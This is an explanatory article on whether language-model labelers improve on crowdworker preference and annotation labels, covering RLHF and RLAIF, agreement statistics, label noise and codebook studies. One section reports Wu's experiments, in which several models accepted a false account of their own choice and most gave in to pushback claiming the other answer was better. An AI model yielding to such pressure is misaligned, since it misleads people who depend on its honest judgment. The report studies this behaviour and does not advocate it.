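# Whether AI labelers improve on noisy crowdworker judgment

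## What do crowdworkers and AI labelers do, and what would count as an improvement?

Data labelers attach judgments to examples so that a machine-learning system can learn from them or a researcher can count them. A labeler might mark an online comment as abusive or acceptable, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. For years, developers and social scientists bought many of these judgments from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks, usually through an online platform and with little training for each task. Language models now do much of this work. A model used this way, called an AI labeler, receives the instructions and texts that a crowdworker would have received and returns a label.

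Labelers who sort comments apply a written rule, and their labels often go straight into a study or a content filter. When labelers choose between two answers, they produce a preference label, which records the answer they judged better. Developers train assistants on preference labels, so whatever labelers tend to favour affects how a widely used product behaves.

### From one choice to a trained assistant

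The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers turn a raw language model into an assistant in three steps. First, they train the model on questions and answers until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. When people provide the preference labels, this process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

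In a prompt adapted from Lambert's book, a user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. The model produces two answers. One briskly tells the user to rehearse, sleep and stop worrying. The other gives much the same advice but opens with some sympathy. A crowdworker reads both, with the developer's guidelines available, and marks a point on a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, while those with an even number of points force a choice. Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the worker preferred that answer to the other, and both may be poor or wrong.

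The reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, the score $r$. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the standard version turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(y_c \mid x) - r(y_r \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the sympathetic answer currently scores 2 and the brisk one 1. The gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that a labeler picks the sympathetic answer. If the crowdworker picked it, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap slightly. If the crowdworker picked the brisk one, the loss is 1.31 and a larger update narrows the gap. The formula treats careful and careless labels the same way. A single label hardly changes the scores, but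 the effect of thousands that lean the same way adds up.

### Replacing the crowdworker with a model

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model chooses the preferred answer, and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Google did this. Their prompt contained instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing request for the number of the preferred answer. They then took the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its next token and rescaled them to sum to one. This gives a soft label, say 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second, which carries more information than a choice alone. They trained the reward model on these soft labels.

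The labeler's choice depended partly on which answer came first in the prompt, especially with smaller models, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. If the sympathetic answer gets 0.8 in first position and 0.5 in second, its label is 0.65. They also found that asking the model to write out its reasoning before choosing consistently brought its labels closer to human ones. Lambert says it is now more common for the model to give an explanation and then a verdict.

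The model still needs a definition of "better". In Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that gave RLAIF its name, people write a list of principles and the labeler uses them to compare two answers. A rubric is a narrower checklist written for one particular prompt. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its ten items range from hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) to looser principles, such as leaving out needless detail. A labeler can score a single answer against a rubric, and developers can use that score directly as the reward.

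A rubric for the panicking presenter might require the answer to acknowledge the user's distress. The brisk answer would then lose because of a sentence that somebody wrote before either answer existed. People have not left the process, but their judgment has moved from the individual pair to the wording of the rule, where one bad phrase can affect every label. (Developers often have a model write the rubrics too, in which case the human contribution moves back a further step.)

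Switching to AI labelers also saves a lot of money. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs roughly \$1 or more, sometimes above \$10 per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs under one cent. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. At those prices a developer might accept somewhat worse labels, so the popularity of AI labelers is weak evidence that their labels are good. Some crowdworkers also use language models to do their tasks, which makes any comparison between "human" and AI labels less clear.

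### Consistency is not accuracy

AI labelers could be better than crowdworkers in several senses. They could be more consistent, with the same item getting the same label each time and from each labeler. Their labels could be closer to a reference label, which is whatever label a comparison treats as correct. Or their labels could be closer to what people in general would say. When the public is divided, there is no single right answer to match, only the proportion of people who would give each label. A labeler can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

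Suppose there are ten pairs of answers to factual questions, where one answer in each pair contains an error and the longer answer is correct in five of the pairs. A labeler that always picks the longer answer will give the same labels every time it runs, but it will be right half the time, no better than chance. A careful but tired crowdworker might get eight pairs right on Monday and eight on Tuesday, with different mistakes each day, so that she contradicts herself on four of the ten. She is much less consistent than the first labeler but a better choice for anyone who wants correct answers.

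Researchers who report consistency often avoid raw percentages of agreement, because labelers can agree often by luck alone when one category is rare. A common alternative is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between labelers and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if chance had paired up the labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0. For two labelers, two categories and no missing labels, the formula reduces to

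$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{o_{01}}{n_0\, n_1}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of labels (two per item), $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of labels in each category, and $o_{01}$ is the number of items on which the labelers disagree.

Suppose two crowdworkers each read the same 100 comments:

| | Second worker: abusive | Second worker: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First worker: abusive | 1 | 4 |
| First worker: acceptable | 4 | 91 |

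They agree on 92 of the 100 comments, which sounds excellent. But each of them marked five comments as abusive, and they share only one. Among the 200 labels there are 10 "abusive" and 190 "acceptable", with 8 disagreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - 199 \times \frac{8}{190 \times 10} \approx 0.16$$

Randomly pairing the 200 labels would produce about 90% agreement, so 92% is only slightly better than chance. If the same 92 matches and 8 disagreements came from comments split evenly between the categories, alpha would be 0.84. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and discard data below 0.667, so the same raw agreement can meet or miss these thresholds depending on how rare the category is.

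On the factual questions, the labeler that counts length has an alpha of 1 between its two runs. The crowdworker has an alpha of 0.24 between Monday and Tuesday if her choices split evenly between first and second answers. Krippendorff's worked example also has six matches in ten, but its categories split less evenly, and its alpha is only 0.095. The formula doesn't use a reference label, so a high alpha is compatible with any amount of error.

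Alpha is meant for labelers who work independently. Two runs of the same AI labeler on one prompt are not independent, so an alpha near 1 between them mostly shows that the model repeats itself. A more informative test is to change something that shouldn't affect the label, as Lee and colleagues did with the order of the answers, and check whether the label stays the same.

### Choosing the reference label

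To say that a labeler is accurate, one has to say accurate against what. Studies use four main kinds of reference:

- An expert's label. This suits tasks where expertise exists, such as checking a medical answer or applying a long codebook to political texts. Experts are expensive, and they disagree with each other too.
- The majority vote of several crowdworkers. Voting removes many individual slips, but if most of the workers make the same mistake, the mistake becomes the correct answer by definition.
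- The population average, for example the share of a representative sample that finds a comment offensive. This is the natural reference when the question is what people think. The workers on a platform are not a representative sample, so their average can miss it.
- An independent fact, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or whether a program passes its tests. It owes nothing to anyone's opinion, but the panicking presenter's two answers have no such fact to settle them.

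The choice of what counts as an improvement can determine in advance whether crowdworkers or AI labelers score higher. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of answers, every labeler makes the same, correct choice on 80. On the other 20, the longer answer contains an error that experts catch and most crowdworkers miss. A typical crowdworker picks the longer answer on 14 of those 20, and an AI labeler picks it on 5.

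| | Match with experts | Match with crowd majority |
|---|---|---|
| AI labeler | 95% | 85% |
| Typical crowdworker | 86% | 94% |

Both rows describe the same labels, but the AI labeler would come out nine points ahead if a researcher scored them against expert judgment, and nine points behind if the researcher had only the crowd's vote.

Lee and colleagues score their AI labeler by how often its choice matches the human annotator's choice in an existing dataset. For the summarization task, they also kept only pairs on which the annotator had expressed high confidence, which removes many of the close calls. This is a sensible way to find the prompt that best reproduces human preferences, which was their purpose. But it cannot show that a labeler is better than the annotators, because the labeler is marked wrong whenever it is right and the annotator is wrong. To compare human and AI feedback,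 they instead trained assistants on each kind of label and had human evaluators judge the results.

### Noise, bias and Lambert's rule of thumb

Errors against a reference can be noise or bias. Noise varies unpredictably between labelers or occasions, so averaging independent labels reduces it. Bias keeps the same direction, and averaging more labels from the same source does not remove it. The tired crowdworker's errors are mostly noise, while the length-counting labeler's are all bias.

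This difference affects what a reward model learns. Suppose the sympathetic answer really is better, and crowdworkers pick it 70% of the time. The score gap that best fits those labels is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Fewer careless labels would have produced a wider gap, but the sign is right, so reinforcement learning will still push the assistant towards sympathy. If an AI labeler instead picks the brisk answer every time, the fitted gap has the wrong sign, and collecting more labels from the same model will only widen the gap.

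Both definitions depend on the reference. If most people like brisk answers and a panel of counsellors does not, a labeler that always picks the brisk answer is biased by the counsellors' standard but a fair guide to the majority's preferences. The definitions also depend on the source of the labels. One crowdworker may consistently favor bullet points while another consistently dislikes them. Each is biased alone, but across a pool of workers these quirks partly cancel and behave like noise. If a developer takes a million labels from a single model, there are no other labelers to cancel that model's quirks.

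Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. He says human data is harder to collect and filter but provides a very reliable signal once that work is done, while AI data is easier to start with but can have unintended, systematic effects on the trained model.

He offers this as practical advice, not as a measured result, and other passages in his book give reason to doubt that human data is low-bias and that AI data is low-noise. He lists biases common in human preference data, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting, and answers that agree with the user. If most crowdworkers share these biases, averaging their labels will not remove them, and human data is not low-bias. He also cites work that found language models to be inconsistent evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with low noise, and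 work that found they favour their own answers, which supports his claim that AI data is high-bias.

So the rule is best treated as a testable hypothesis. If it holds, crowdworkers' errors should mostly cancel out when several of them label the same item. AI labels should stay the same across repeated runs and changes in wording that don't alter the meaning, and their errors should consistently go in the same direction.

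## How noisy are crowdworkers' labels, and how much of the noise is error?

Lambert's rule of thumb implies that crowdworkers' errors mostly cancel out. Whether they do depends on why crowdworkers disagree. Two crowdworkers may pick different answers because one misclicked or because they want different things from a chatbot, and both cases lower measured agreement in the same way.

### How often people agree

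Several of the experiments below use HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time on average. Anthropic had selected the workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were and did not filter them by agreement, so the figure describes a lightly screened workforce.

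If choices split evenly between the two answers, 63% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.26. The share of labels that are wrong depends on how accurate the researchers are. If they are always right, 37% of the workers' labels are wrong. If researchers and workers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each group is right about 76% of the time, because $0.755^2 + 0.245^2 \approx 0.63$. Some pairs may also have no right answer, and disagreement about those isn't error.

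New participants match these labels even less often. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and had each compare 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. They agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because Anthropic's workers were asked to pick the more harmful answer in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, whereas Wu's participants were always asked to pick the better one.

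Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, report a higher figure. They had two groups judge 209 pairs: highly educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training, and outside annotators from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a tie where the other saw a winner. Without a tie option, some of these ties would have become opposite verdicts. The prompts also included mathematics and tables, where a bad answer is easier to spot.

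*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 Anthropic pairs after an hour of training. Two students labeled each pair and could choose "no preference." They agreed on 59% of pairs, compared with about 36% expected by chance, given how often they used each option. So the training and a relevant degree did not make people agree much more.

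### Four reasons to pick different answers

Suppose two crowdworkers disagree about the panicking presenter's two answers. There are at least four possible reasons:

- A slip. One worker misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, and would correct the label if she saw it again.
- An absent opinion. One worker doesn't care which answer is better, but the form requires a choice.
- An ambiguous item or instruction. One worker takes "better" to mean more useful for tomorrow's talk, while the other takes it to mean kinder.
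- A difference of value. Both read carefully and understood the question in the same way, but one wants sympathy from a chatbot and the other finds it irritating.

Nobody can tell from a single label whether it reflects a slip, the lack of an opinion, the labeler's values or their reading of the instructions. Showing people the same pair again helps, because those who slipped or had no opinion tend to contradict themselves, while those with different values tend to repeat their choices. People who interpret the instructions differently may also be consistent, so separating ambiguity from values usually requires rewording the instructions.

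In *Safe RLHF (2023)*, crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference that combined helpfulness and safety. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about how to weigh the two criteria. Even after the split, crowdworkers disagreed on about a third of the comparisons.

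Dsouza and Kovatchev found that few pairs are ambiguous under every format. Their students compared answers directly and also scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and mostly different items drew strong disagreement in the two formats.

### Participants who defend a choice they did not make

Wu's main experiment with people tests how firmly they hold their preferences. Choice blindness is a person's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the alternative. In the original choice blindness experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

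Wu's participants read a conversation, saw two answers side by side and picked the better one. On half of the trials, they then saw the chosen answer by itself on a second page, where they were asked to explain their choice. On four of each participant's 20 trials, that page instead showed the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that correctly mentioned Venus when explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The second page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

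The participants' reasons were more mixed. In 42 of the 200 cases, the reason drew on the swapped answer. In 69, about a third, participants defended their original answer, which the page no longer showed, without objecting to the swap. Another 71 reasons were too vague to trace to either answer.

The 91% doesn't measure how often preference labels are wrong, because participants had already made their choices and the experiment did not test whether those choices were careless or unstable. Labeling platforms also do not secretly swap answers, and Wu notes that professional ones often keep both answers in view. The experiment does give reason to distrust written justifications as a check on labels, since many people will justify whichever answer is in front of them. Testing whether people would make the same choice again requires repeating the original comparison, which Wu leaves for future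 work.

### The same test on AI labelers

Wu also tested fifteen language models, none newer than 2025, on 200 HH-RLHF pairs. Each model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

This test was easier than the human version, because the conversation still contained both answers and the model's own explanation. When Wu had the models initially give a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false account. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every case. Wu's abstract describes a surge from near zero to over 50%, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of most of the models.

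Social pressure had a much larger effect. In this condition the message described the model's choice correctly, but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. (A coding error spoiled this condition for the other two.)

Wu takes these results as a warning against simply replacing human annotators with models. In an ordinary labeling run, though, the model sees each pair once and nobody disputes its label. The narrower practical risk is that if the prompt or the conversation under review contains someone's opinion about which answer is better, the label may follow it. The experiment also doesn't show that people are harder to sway, because Wu didn't put human participants under the same pressure.

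### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

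They place labels on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes are at one end and reveal nothing. Constructed preferences are in the middle. People form these judgments on the spot from whatever seems salient, so the labels carry some information but may change with the wording. Genuine preferences are at the other end and stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers ratings that come from inattention or confusion about the task.

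Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100, for cases where one person had given exactly the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44. One annotator scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

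These proportions cover only the inconsistent cases, so they are little help in estimating how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The researchers also classified these cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so every inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude. An annotator who moved the slider carelessly would produce the same pattern.

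Their broader count also needs care, because it includes pairs with different answers, which people can reasonably score differently. The same person had scored both items in 683 closely matching PRISM pairs, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt. The evidence on wording from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, is cleaner, though it rests on only three pairs of prompts. People scored requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 281 such comparisons, the scores differed by no more than 15 points 71% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

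Filtering inconsistent annotators out of PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix simulates panels of five annotators and compares them with panels from the full pool. The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when it came from the less consistent half. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

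Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm labels more permissive. However, they measure inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, relative to random sets of prompts that the same person rated. They do not compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. By their measure, someone who scores every privacy prompt at 90 is very consistent, while someone who gives a low score to looking up a company's address and a high score to tracking an ex-partner may count as inconsistent, even though the distinction is sensible. So the filter may have removed people with no opinion, or people who judge case by case and are more permissive. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters a good deal, but not that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

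### How much of the disagreement is taste?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement between people in *Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024, and found a larger role for taste. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read a sample of these pairs and recorded possible causes of each disagreement. The table leaves out causes at 5% or below, and a pair can have more than one cause.

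| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

About a fifth of these disagreements come from unclear requests, the most obvious case of ambiguity. Disagreements caused by errors in an answer are the closest to labeling mistakes, since some annotators presumably missed an error that others caught, though annotators can also differ over how much an error matters. Most of the remaining causes are matters of taste or value, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements.

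It is less clear that the annotators had those predilections, because the researchers inferred causes from the answers without asking the annotators. If one answer is long and the other short, a misclick or a choice by someone who didn't care looks like a disagreement about length. They had no category for annotators without an opinion. The researchers' agreement with each other on the causes gave alphas of 0.68 and 0.62, close to the usual cut-off of 0.667. The table is better read as showing how often taste could explain a disagreement than how often it did.

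Dsouza and Kovatchev's students provide a rough check because each of them judged the same pairs twice, once by direct comparison and once through separate scores. They reversed their own preference on about 12% of pairs, while two different students reversed each other on 14% to 19%, depending on the format. If stable differences in taste caused most of the disagreement, students should contradict each other much more often than they contradict themselves, but the gap is modest. In this small study at least, a good part of the apparent disagreement between people could be individual inconsistency. The change of format probably caused some of that inconsistency, and the instructions were deliberately vague.

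### What cleaning the labels removes

Suppose 60% of users prefer the sympathetic answer to the presenter's question and 40% prefer the brisk one. With careful labels from a representative group, the best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If random mistakes flip a fifth of the labels, the sympathetic answer's share drops to 56% and the gap to 0.24. If instead a third of the workers have no opinion and choose at random, its share drops to about 57%. Removing either kind of noise brings the share back towards 60%, so the data describe users more accurately. If the workers without an opinion lean towards the longer answer rather than choosing at random, removing their labels helps even more.

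If the developer also removes the 40% who prefer the brisk answer, the remaining labels are unanimous, and the reward model learns to always score the sympathetic answer higher. Agreement has gone up, but the developer can no longer see that two in five users wanted the brisk one. Taking a majority vote has the same effect, because a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split both become one label for the sympathetic answer.

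Zhang and colleagues found this problem in reward models, which favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.66 even when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Using every annotator's label did not solve the problem by itself, but the researchers got better results when they also trained the model to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

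Some automatic cleaning methods do not distinguish between mistakes and minority views. *RLTHF (2025)* describes training a reward model on all the human labels and then flipping every label that differs from the model's prediction. This flipped 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Assistants trained on the flipped labels did better overall, which suggests that the procedure corrected more mistakes than it introduced. But if a reward model predicts the majority's preferences, its predictions will differ from the labels of a consistent minority as readily as from those of a careless worker, and an overall win rate can't be used to tell whose labels were flipped.

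Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use a subtler correction. They point out that workers are unlikely to make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, so they estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using features such as the length of the answers and how hard the text is to predict. Training then gives less weight to labels that are more likely to be flipped, and can reverse the most doubtful ones. Their model assumes that people share one underlying pattern of preference and that outside factors such as distraction corrupt it, so a real split in taste could look like a high rate of error.

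### What flipped labels do to training

Xu and colleagues motivate their method with the figure that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can reduce alignment performance by 30%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) reported this figure in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, with an important condition.

To control the error rate exactly, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to define the correct choice for every pair, then introduced errors. They trained a small assistant on the resulting labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts the assistant from preference labels without a separate reward model. They then measured its win rate, the share of its answers that the large reward model rated above those it gave before this training. While fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, an extra 10 percentage points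 of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. The drop reached 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% were already wrong, and training still helped even at 45%.

Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of labels in real preference data are noisy, so the alarming figure applies at or above the top of that range.

Other researchers found that reward models tolerate random flips well. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, report that reward models were fairly robust on every dataset they tried, although the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. Wu found the same pattern with two reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Simple arithmetic explains most of it. If a share $p$ of careful labels favours the better answer and a random fraction $e$ of labels is flipped, the observed share $p'$ satisfies

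$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, the better answer still gets the majority, but by a smaller margin. The table shows the effect for a pair on which 90% of careful labels favour one answer, alongside the drop in accuracy that Wu measured with the smaller reward model.

| Labels flipped | Observed share for the better answer | Best-fitting score gap | Fall in accuracy (Wu) |
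|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, so it stays high until the labels are nearly random. The average gap between the scores starts shrinking as soon as any labels are flipped. In Wu's experiment, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the 86-million-parameter model and about 33% for the 2-billion-parameter model. Doubling every score would restore the gap, so the halving doesn't mean the reward model lost half of what it had learned. The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning because developers balance the score against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they can adjust that balance.

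Measured accuracy can also understate the damage, because the test labels contain errors too. If a quarter of them are wrong at random, a true fall of 9 points appears as only 4.5. Wu therefore ran another test, in which a language model wrote up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and a reward model trained on corrupted labels chose the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored that choice. The benefit of choosing among more answers shrank as corruption rose, and disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted reward model still gave its choices higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed the problem.

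So the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Gao and colleagues measured how good the trained assistant was, while Shen, Sharma and Qin looked mainly at whether a reward model still ranked answers correctly. Both kinds of measurement show small losses at first and a steep fall near 50%. In Wu's data, accuracy fell 4.5 points as corruption rose from 0 to 30%, then almost 13 more as it rose to 50%. Wu also added this corruption on top of any errors already in HH-RLHF, whereas Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by definition.

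Which labels are flipped also matters. In two further tests, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the widest score gaps in one and the narrowest in the other. Flipping the clear cases left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping the close ones almost destroyed it. Wu argues that this makes real labels especially vulnerable, since people are least certain about close calls. But a worker who guesses on close calls gets about half of them wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them, which makes the error systematic within that group. Gao and colleagues came nearer to real uncertainty by making labels more random as the two answers became closer in quality. At the same overall error rate, this noise did about as much harm as flipping labels at random.

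## Do AI labelers beat crowdworkers when a text has to be sorted by a written rule?

People sorting texts by a written rule have fewer reasons to disagree than people judging chatbot answers. A worker deciding whether a tweet is about content moderation needs a definition and some attention, and her own tastes hardly matter. Social scientists call such a set of definitions and rules a codebook, and the people who apply it coders.

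Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made an early claim that models outdo crowdworkers at this kind of task. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, they gave ChatGPT instructions but no worked examples and had it sort 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and frame (for example, whether a text presents content moderation as a problem or a solution). They treated labels from trained research assistants as correct. Averaged over four sets of texts, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and each label cost about a thirtieth as much.

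Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, list the agreement rates from that experiment: 56% for the MTurk workers, 79% for the research assistants and 91–97% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure compares the model with itself, so it mainly shows that ChatGPT repeats its answers. The research assistants' figure matters more, because if they disagreed on about a fifth of the labels, the "correct" label was debatable for a fair number of texts, and some apparent errors by both the model and the workers may not have been errors.

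These results came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. A follow-up, *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, extended the data to 9,777 texts, including tweets from 2023 meant to rule out that models were reproducing their training data.

### Fourteen tasks under the same codebooks

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) ran a broader comparison with newer models. They took 14 published political science studies and reduced each to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent or a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a security threat. For each question, they drew 100 texts at random from the original collection.

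The three researchers, all PhD students with training in political science, labeled every text separately and did not discuss difficult cases. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), then applied the same codebooks. 165 crowdworkers in the United States, about eleven per codebook, each labeled 20 of the texts for one task.

Nakamura and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha to compare how well each labeler agrees with the three coders and how well the coders agree with each other, without treating anyone's labels as correct. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the coders scored 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

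A model that agrees with the coders as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as they are, provided that its mistakes are independent of theirs. For example, if coders sort texts into two categories, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then two coders will agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of texts. A model that is also right 80% of the time will agree with each coder on 68%, while a model that is always right will agree with each on 80%. The slightly higher figures on the seven harder tasks could mean that the models were less noisy than the coders, or that the models' readings of the codebook fell somewhere between those of three people who understood it differently.

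The models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did. On the 20 texts per task that the crowdworkers labeled, mean alpha with the coders was 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers, a gap of 0.129 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.226). The gap did not depend much on how well the coders agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where they agreed best on the full samples, the models averaged 0.36 and the crowdworkers 0.21. On the other seven, the models averaged 0.30 and the crowdworkers 0.19.

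| What the labelers looked for | Models' alpha with coders | Crowdworkers' alpha with coders | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.50 | 0.12 | +0.38 |
| Climate change as a security issue | 0.36 | 0.02 | +0.34 |
| Taxes | 0.66 | 0.32 | +0.34 |
| Allocation of public funds | 0.32 | 0.08 | +0.24 |
| The art of ruling | 0.23 | 0.05 | +0.18 |
| Negative campaigning | 0.43 | 0.26 | +0.17 |
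| Fiscal policy | 0.53 | 0.36 | +0.17 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 0.23 | 0.13 | +0.10 |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.20 | 0.14 | +0.06 |
| Commercial issues | 0.43 | 0.37 | +0.05 |
| Gun control | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Finance | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Western dysfunction | 0.22 | 0.43 | −0.22 |

The models came out ahead on 11 of the 14 tasks. With 20 texts and about eleven workers per task, individual rows are probably too noisy to interpret, including the three exceptions. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* suggests that the choice between experts and crowdworkers may depend on whether a concept shows on the surface of a text or has to be inferred. That distinction doesn't obviously explain these results, since taxes and finance are both surface topics and the models did better on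 only one of them. The gun control row is also uninformative because both the models and the crowdworkers agreed with the coders slightly less than chance would predict.

All of these alphas are also below the usual cut-off of 0.667, most of them far below it. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the 20 texts, but the models' averages on the full samples were below the cut-off too.

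### How the choice of texts affects the gap

For each task, Nakamura and colleagues gave the crowdworkers the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least, so half of the workers' texts came from the most disputed tenth of the sample. This is a sensible way to study ambiguity, but it makes the average gap hard to generalize to an ordinary collection of texts.

For two of the tasks, climate security and fiscal policy, the researchers also recruited five political scientists with relevant expertise to label the same texts. The table shows how often members of each group gave the same label as an expert.

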